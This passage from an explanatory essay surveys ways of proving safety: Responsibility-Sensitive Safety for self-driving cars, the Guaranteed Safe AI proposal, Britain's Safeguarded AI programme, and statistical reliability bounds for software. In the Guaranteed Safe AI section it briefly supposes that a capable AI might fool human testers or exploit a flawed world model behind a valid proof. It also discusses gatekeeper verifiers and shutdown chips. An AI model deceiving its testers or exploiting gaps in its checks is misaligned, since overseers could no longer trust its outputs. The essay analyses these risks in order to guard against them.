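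To get from this formula to a proof about a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. While the gap is safe, there are no restrictions on how the rear car drives. Once the gap becomes dangerous, the car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a during the reaction time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still, it must not set off.

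The proof is by induction. If the gap is safe at some moment, either it stays safe for the rest of the journey and there is no collision, or there is a first moment when it becomes dangerous. At that moment the gap is still just large enough for a proper response to prevent a collision, however the front car brakes within its limit. The rear car therefore gets from each safe moment to the next without a collision, and the argument repeats.

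Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view. They set a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each other road user. A car that keeps to the strictest limit satisfies them all, so the calculation needs little computing power. They then prove a result they call "utopia": if every road user follows the rules, nobody collides. Because this depends on every human driver and pedestrian complying, it is mainly evidence that the rules don't contradict each other.

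The original proofs were written for human readers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version for cars travelling one behind another, made with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that can handle continuous motion as well as discrete decisions. The same project turned the verified model into Python code for simulations, in a way that ensures the safety proof also applies to the code.

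### Where the RSS proof can fail

The proof depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and a car following at the minimum gap may hit it. A higher b_max would cover this case but require longer gaps. At the extreme, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, which means a gap of about 88 metres in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make similar choices about people. In one illustration, they keep cars at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian standing in a residential road, assuming she accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slows down at the same rate. A footnote estimates the sprinter Usain Bolt's acceleration at about 3 metres per second squared, which is above this limit.

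Mobileye says regulators should set these values, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a developer's safety model must include, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but does not specify their values.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) reviewed RSS and found that its distance formula allows some crashes. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the project. The formula assumes that the cars are closest together at the start or when both have stopped, which is correct only if the rear car has the weaker brakes. The original proof states this condition, but only in passing. Suppose the two cars in the example swap brakes, so that the rear car can brake at 8 and the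 front car at only 4. With a one-second reaction time, the formula then gives a minimum gap of 4.6 metres. But the cars are now closest while both are still moving, and the rear car needs 9.6 metres. A car following at 6 metres would satisfy the formula and still hit the car in front. The paper provides a corrected equation.

Their other objection is harder to answer, because nobody knows the true values of the variables. The rear car's braking depends on its tyres, the slope, the bend and whether it has just driven through a puddle. The front car's braking depends on whether its owner has fitted better brakes. Even on the same stretch of snowy road, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the rear car's wheels are slightly to one side, on ice. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps from 1.4 metres, if the follower has excellent brakes and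 the leader poor ones, to 727 metres, if the follower is on ice and the leader has excellent grip. A company could prove its car safe by making it always keep the longer gap, but that would make the car impractical on dry roads.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour. Within each region the variables have firm limits, so engineers can prove that a gap is safe without making it absurdly long. A separate part of the system estimates which region the car is in and switches to a more cautious one when needed, for example when the car approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. They admit that uncertainty remains, but all of it is now about whether the car has picked the right region. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

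The formula takes the gap and the speeds as given, but a real car has to measure them and can get them wrong. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, identifies neural networks as a big source of perception errors. Mobileye's answer is to use redundant sensing systems. If two independent systems can each detect every object, and each has a one in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and thick fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at once. Checking directly that the two systems hardly ever fail together would take about as much driving as Mobileye was trying to avoid.

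Another reply is to build the uncertainty into the rules. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a variant called perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS. The perception system produces a set of possible situations instead of just one, and the car takes only actions that are safe in all of them. If the set contains the true situation with 99% probability, the action is safe with at least that probability. This is a sensible repair, but it turns the theorem into a statistical claim that depends on how accurately the network estimates its own errors. If the network is overconfident when it misjudges pedestrians, for example, the real probability of safety may be lower than 99%.

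The last objection is that RSS proves only that the car is not to blame, and a blameless car can still hurt people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed. If she steps out when it is too close to stop, and it hits her, the car "is not responsible". A court might agree, but her injury would still count under positive risk balance, which compares total harm. The fifth rule partly answers the objection by requiring the car to swerve or brake if that would prevent the crash without causing another. But it doesn't require the car to slow down beforehand when a pedestrian looks distracted, as a careful driver might.

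### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. RSS fits this pattern quite well. Its world model is the equations of motion with limits on braking and acceleration, its specification is that the car must not cause a collision, and the inductive proof serves as the verifier.

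The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check its outputs. For example, an AI that manages a power grid would propose a plan, which would take effect only if the verifier could show that it met the specification. This is an advantage over verifying the network directly, because researchers can prove few useful properties of large networks.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

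| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models that people made | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
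| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Randomised tests based on a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks define some of the concepts | Automated search for failures, using the system's outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI in parts, each audited by people | The same search, using internal states as well |
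| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what is still uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

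A developer can mix levels, for instance by modelling the sensors rigorously and the people nearby more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough, which excludes nearly all the testing that AI companies do now. But the guarantee also depends on the other two columns. A level 10 proof about a level 1 world model establishes what happens in a black-box simulator, and someone would still have to show that the simulator resembles the world.

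In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the bolder claim that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area. Their main argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. A very capable AI might fool human testers, but people could require it to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and a simple program could check the proof. They accept that an AGI might turn out to be safe without such proof, but argue that humanity couldn't be highly confident of its safety in advance.

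Even a clever AI can't prove a false theorem, which is a good reason to prefer a proof to its assurances. But the proven action may still be unsafe, because the AI may find a true theorem about a model that is wrong in a way it can exploit. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. Tegmark and Omohundro want to close such gaps with verified hardware that reveals tampering, but verifying that hardware also requires a physical model.

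Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which takes a more modest position. It allows that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees, since researchers might instead extract a readable policy from a network and prove properties of that policy. It also recommends continuing to use less demanding methods, such as tests, alongside guaranteed safe AI.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

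Most criticism of the approach concerns the world model. A household robot or a medical adviser deals with people, and nobody has an accurate mathematical model of a person. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that building one may be infeasible, and point out that a model which could predict human behaviour would itself be an AGI. They propose specifying a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe for every action in the set. RSS treats the car in front the same way.

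The more possible events a proof covers, the less the system can safely do. A robot that must be safe whatever a person does can hardly move, because the person might fall onto its arm. Whoever writes the model therefore has to leave out some things people can do, and the theorem doesn't apply when people do them.

A related reply is to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues show that the system will then be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If a controller acts ten times a second and its model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety is 96% for an hour but only 42% for a day. These are lower limits, and the controller may do much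 better, because most errors in a model don't cause harm. But even a flawless proof guarantees little over a long period unless the model is extremely accurate. The value of ε usually comes from observation, so the guarantee again rests partly on statistics.

The practical remedy is to make a narrower guarantee. A developer can limit a deployment to a short period and verify the system again before extending that period. A monitor can watch for signs that the model of the world is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup system. In a self-driving car, the backup has to be able to bring the car to a safe stop, not just switch off.

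Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only pose a serious threat if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such an AI is possible, then so are accurate models of the world. That conclusion seems hasty, because ruling out every harmful outcome takes a much more complete model than finding one harmful plan that works. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no human could audit. Their more convincing argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down where a regulator can challenge them. But a test in real traffic can reveal something that nobody thought to write down.

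Narrowing a safety claim can make it much easier to prove, as an example from biology shows. One proposed application is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. Even a perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to build that model, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to discover by observation. A more modest goal is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain specified pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof mostly concerns software and hardware, and engineers know how to produce proofs of that kind. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

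Other narrow goals they suggest are computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. These seem achievable and worth having, but they protect only against particular failures. A proof that a chip shuts down on command doesn't show that the AI running on it was safe until then.

### Specifications that leave out harms

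A good world model doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. If a developer uses something measurable instead, such as the number of complaints, an AI that is good at reducing complaints may do so in ways that leave people no better off. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

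Even a clear specification may omit a harm that its writers never considered. A specification about collisions, for example, would not cover robotaxis getting in the way of emergency responders, as happened in San Francisco. An engineer can add a rule about fire engines, but usually only after someone has noticed the problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is partly true, but human testers can object to behaviour that breaks no written rule, while a verifier checks only the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by criticising a draft specification or finding cases where two drafts conflict. This could catch many omissions, though people would still have to decide which draft was right.

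### Undecidability

Some critics argue that proofs of AI safety are mathematically impossible. They can point to Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open a certain valve. If a checker could do this, it could also be used to tell whether any program stops. Given a program P that has nothing to do with valves, we could write a new program that runs P to the end and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if P stops, so checking the new program would tell us whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

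Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not a proof about a particular program. CompCert and seL4 are real programs with proofs of quite demanding properties. A verifier that guards an AI's outputs can also reject whatever it can't prove safe. It will then reject some safe plans, so developers have an incentive to build systems whose safety is easy to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, replacing some neural networks with ordinary software that does the same job. Many controllers also run for a fixed number of steps on inputs of a fixed size. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to these systems, but the number of cases to check is still an obstacle.

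The practical version of the objection is stronger. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would keep to its original goal, except for an imaginary design that needs far too much computing power. Rice's theorem neither supports nor refutes this, and no proof so far covers anything close to an AGI. Goertzel adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply convincingly that today's theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A proof is much more likely to fail because of errors about people and cells than because of errors about quantum gravity.

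### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and by doing so to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

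In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. He also thought it more likely than not that the selection would have ended without a winner. The programme would instead expand its toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

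Dalrymple has since handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million meant for specialised AI has gone to the toolkit. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

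The new priorities move much of the work closer to verifying chips and programs, where specifications are easier to write and the model has less need to account for people. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so it isn't evidence that the original idea was technically unworkable, but the programme is now putting less effort into testing that idea.

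Some of the research still concerns physical systems under AI control, such as electricity grids. One method uses certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. A barrier function, for example, assigns a number to every state of the grid, with every dangerous state above some threshold. If the grid starts below the threshold and the verifier proves that the controller never lets the number rise, the grid never reaches a dangerous state in the model. An AI can search for such a function by trial and error, since the verifier will reject a bad one.

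People will still have to check the specifications, so Ammann's plan also includes tools that show reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions behind a proof. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

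## Failure-free operation as statistical proof

Proofs about a power grid or a car depend partly on observation, for example of how often the model of the world is wrong. A developer can also skip the model, run the finished system for a long time and use its record to work out how high its failure rate could still be. Even a record with no failures supports a much weaker claim than most people expect.

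### The failure-free bound

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in every hour of operation. It gets through one hour with probability 1 − p and through n hours in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). If n is large, a system with failure rate p would need a lot of luck to finish without a failure, and a worse system would need even more. An engineer who wants to claim with confidence C that the rate is below p has to test for long enough that this luck has a probability of only 1 − C:

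e^(−pn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / p

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, the engineer has to run it for 3,000 hours without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The test takes 4,600 hours at 99% confidence and 700 hours at 50%.

The usual target for the most critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

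The same formula works for miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied it to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and 3 divided by p gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

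One death during the test doesn't end it, but it makes it longer. The company now needs enough miles that a car as deadly as human drivers would have at most one death with a probability of only 5%, and that takes about 435 million miles. (If the company hoped for a clean record and extended the test only after the death, it gave itself two chances to pass, so its real confidence is a little below 95%.)

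The test also fails many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet twice as safe will have, on average, 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and only a 22% chance of having none. Even a fleet ten times as safe will fail about a quarter of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous.

### RAND's billions of miles

Kalra and Paddock are better known for much larger figures, which they calculated to answer different questions. For all of them, they assumed 95% confidence and the same hundred cars.

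| What the company wants to show about deaths | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower, with a 50% chance of success | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 500 years |
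| The same, if the rate is really only 5% lower | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate. A count of x deaths has a random error of about √x, so at 95% confidence the relative error is 1.96/√x. It reaches 20% when x is 96. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many deaths, and a safer fleet would have to drive further before its death rate could be measured as precisely.

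In the 5-billion-mile comparison, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 43. That difference of 11 is only just larger than chance could plausibly explain, so the company will see a convincing difference about half the time. To raise its chances to 80%, it has to drive 11 billion miles. Detecting half as large an improvement takes roughly four times the distance, so a 5% improvement takes nearly 20 times as many miles as a 20% improvement.

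If anything, these figures are too low, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as a known constant. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a company that spent decades on its test would be comparing its cars with an outdated human death rate.

"Driving to Safety" concludes that test driving alone cannot show that cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries before the public uses them, and recommends adding other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests. This is right for deaths, but more frequent events require less driving. A fleet must drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it injures no more people than human drivers do, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for crashes. Waymo's fleet has also grown far beyond a hundred cars, so it can drive the same distance in less time.

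### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. For none of them to be likely in the life of the fleet, each can happen only about once in a billion hours.

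In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around the impossibly long test. Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten it enough. In their example, the software is allowed to fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or once in 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear, and flight computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

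Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testers can run the necessary tests in about 16 months. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right.

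Another idea is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the first six bugs in a program had failure rates that fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same effect in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing improved reliability less than fourfold. It also cites data on some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

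Redundancy seems more promising because it works well for hardware. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority output, so the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. Testers can feasibly check the one-in-a-million figure for each version.

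But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail too. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the system in the example could fail as often as once in 100 hours or not at all.

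Testers can't establish that redundant versions fail independently by watching for joint failures. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions will fail together only about once in several billion hours. The real rate might be as high as once in 10 million hours, and a hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure. To rule out that higher rate, testers would have to run the complete system for as long as they would have to run one without redundancy. Mobileye's argument for redundant sensors has the same problem.

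Redundancy can still improve reliability. Knight and Leveson's experiment also showed large average gains, but nobody can measure the gain for one particular system at the level of reliability an airliner needs.

### An even chance of doing it again

A 95% confidence level describes a testing procedure, but an airline passenger might rather know how likely the software is to run for another 1,000 hours without failing, given that it has already done so for 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, and a fixed rule determines how evidence changes that belief.

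Let λ be the unknown failure rate, and suppose the observer finds every value of λ equally plausible before the test. A system with rate λ runs for t₀ hours without failing with probability e^(−λt₀). If it does not fail, the plausibility of each rate is then proportional to this probability, so high rates become implausible. Scaling this to integrate to 1 gives the observer's probability density for λ, which is t₀·e^(−λt₀).

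At a given rate λ, the system survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). To get a single answer, the observer averages this over all rates, weighted by how plausible each now is:

P(no failure for another t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀·e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability of no failure in the next t hours is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the software an even chance of lasting another billion.

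The result depends on which starting belief represents "ignorance". Littlewood and Strigini give a general formula, and another common choice raises the chance from 50% to 71%. They argue that this choice doesn't matter when the evidence falls short by several orders of magnitude. If an observer can test a system for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that its typical time to failure is a million hours, she essentially has to believe that before she starts.

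An observer might believe that a system is safe because its developers used good methods. But if a method has worked in all n earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is one in twelve. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody knows the earlier projects succeeded, and hardly anybody knows that for a target like 10⁻⁹.

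### What the record has to be a record of

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that the test resembles later use, and that somebody notices every failure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on judging software by how it has run, describes these conditions as so strict that they almost rule out the method for most software. An engineer can't relax them slightly and lose only a little confidence, because at many points in software a tiny difference in the input leads to completely different behaviour. A change in how people use the program may trigger an instruction that never ran in the test.

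The conditions about use and noticing failures are both hard to meet for a self-driving car. A hundred million miles on dry motorways are little evidence of how safe the car is on snowy streets. Nobody will overlook a death, but developers usually test with an operator who takes over in an emergency. They then have to work out whether the car would have crashed without her, as Kalra and Paddock describe. If they wrongly decide that it wouldn't have, they leave a failure out of the record.

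A software update breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. Strictly, the count should go back to zero, even if the update only fixed a bug. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault may be. The only direct evidence that a fix introduced no new fault is another long run without failure. A company that updates its cars every month would need about 15,000 of them, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, to complete 275 million miles on one version.

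Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suggest that miles driven before a change to the driving software may still count if the car has a simple, separate safety system that can stop it and the developer leaves that system unchanged. The overall crash rate might then stay about the same. They offer this only as a first approximation, because new driving software will also put the car in new kinds of dangerous situations.

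Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict how much the car would improve from update to update. Using 51 months of Waymo's records of disengagements, in which control passes to the human driver, they compared eight models of how software improves as developers fix it. The best estimate was that, by the end of the period, the car would typically drive 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Such forecasts help with planning tests, but they reject them as evidence about rare and serious failures. If the latest update had made the car far more dangerous, the model would still predict improvement until a failure occurred.

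### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The failure-free bound does not use anything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has beliefs that detailed. An engineer who fills the gaps with a convenient probability distribution may make optimistic assumptions without noticing.

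Zhao and colleagues propose "conservative Bayesian inference", in which the engineer states only what she can justify and the method makes the least favourable assumptions about the rest. In their main example, the developer aims for cars 100 times as safe as human drivers and is 90% confident before the road test that it has succeeded. The developer has no view on how unsafe the cars are if it has failed.

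For a test without deaths, the least favourable assumption is that cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and that cars that miss it are only just more dangerous than human drivers, because slightly bad cars are the hardest to detect. Call these two death rates per mile ε and p. The odds that the cars are good start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death, they grow by a factor of e^((p − ε)n), because good cars are more likely to produce such a record. A 95% probability means odds of 19 to 1, so the factor has to be 19/9, or about 2.1. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε a hundredth of that, n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. The comparison is loose, because the 95% is now a degree of belief about these particular cars.

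The required mileage depends mostly on the developer's initial confidence. A developer who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than in the RAND calculation. One who starts out 95% confident needs none, because she already has the confidence that the test was supposed to provide. The safety argument therefore rests more on the reasons for the initial 90% confidence than on the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that verifying a simple safety system by conventional means could provide these reasons, but they say that justifying a belief strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars is an unsolved problem.

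After a death, the method requires many more miles. The least favourable assumption is now that good cars almost never kill anybody, because a death is then strong evidence that the cars are not good. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car's death rate is below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, and with that limit one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Such a large increase can be defended, because a developer who was 90% sure that its cars were 100 times as safe as human drivers, and then saw one kill somebody within 69 million miles, should probably doubt its original reasons.

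### A backup that may be perfect

The usual calculation for redundant systems, which multiplies the components' failure probabilities, doesn't work for software because two complex programs may tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem for systems in which one of the two programs, or channels, is so simple that it might have no faults.

Littlewood encountered the problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody would have believed it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

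Call the main channel A and the backup B. An ordinary calculation would need the probability that both fail in the same emergency. Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does. Whether B is imperfect doesn't change from one emergency to the next, so a hard emergency that defeats A makes it no more likely. The two probabilities are therefore independent, and the chance that the system fails in an emergency is at most

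p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that A fails and p_B the probability that B is imperfect.

Nobody knows these two numbers exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby cover such shared causes with a separate probability C, and assume that the system always fails if a shared cause exists. The limit becomes

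C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for shared causes. A fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The system then fails at most about twice in 100,000 emergencies. Testers can check A's figure in a feasible time, and a 1% chance of imperfection is a modest claim for a simple device that engineers have thoroughly analysed.

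This gives formal verification a role in a statistical argument. A proof that B meets its specification is good evidence that B is perfect, though the specification may still be wrong. But Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in estimating the probability that a system is imperfect, so the 1% is a judgement.

The shared causes limit what better engineering can achieve. Cutting B's chance of imperfection to 0.1% improves the total only from 2 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000, and even a certainly perfect backup would leave it at 1 in 100,000. A 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 shows how such a cause can get past several layers of protection. Two engines stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks had plenty. The aircraft relied on whichever of its two fuel computers seemed healthier, but that one could not pass its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored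 the fuel level, but the warning system did not use its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

The argument also works best for machines with a safe state, such as shutdown for a reactor. A backup that acts unnecessarily can itself be dangerous, for example by stopping a car on a motorway. Littlewood and Rushby therefore include the risk from these false alarms in the total risk.

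### Why airliners fly anyway

Regulators certified airliners that depend on software without waiting for any of these methods. DO-178, the aviation industry's guidance on software, sets no failure rate for it, because the committee that wrote the guidance found no way to estimate one that deserved enough confidence. The guidance instead describes good practice in development and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the position as requiring a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

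In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini describe two groups that disagree with them. Some engineers think that nobody can put a probability on a design fault and that demanding one encourages self-deception. Others use the infeasibility results to defend DO-178, arguing that if no test can show 10⁻⁹, regulators were right not to ask for one. Littlewood and Strigini answer that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probabilities. They seem right about this, and right to complain that the industry has collected very little evidence on which practices work. They deny setting a universal limit on what anyone can show, since a few lines of code in a reactor and a national air traffic system have little in common.

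Airliners have nevertheless been extremely reliable. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus's flight controls, which use separately developed programs for redundancy, had flown a very large number of hours with apparently no critical failure in the redundant parts.

The sociologist John Downer tries to explain this in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). He agrees that no test or model could establish such low failure rates in advance, so the calculations behind a new airliner's certificate cannot work in principle. He argues that they work in practice because manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new airliner takes most of its technology from earlier ones that have flown for many millions of hours and whose accidents investigators have studied in detail, and that record is the real evidence for the new design. Downer doesn't extend the same trust to nuclear reactors, which are far fewer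 and have no comparable record.

Littlewood and Strigini had considered a similar route in 1993. A manufacturer could make a series of small improvements and leave each in service long enough to build up a convincing record. They doubted that this would work for complex software, where a small change can have large effects. The Boeing 737 MAX later gave their doubts some support. Earlier 737s had a service record of half a century, but it contained no evidence about the software Boeing added to the MAX, which could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Two of the new aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

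Downer's explanation is only partly encouraging for self-driving cars. A large robotaxi fleet builds up experience quickly, and its developer can investigate every crash. But the developer may retrain the driving software well before any one version has a long enough record to support a claim about deaths.

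## Comparison with human drivers

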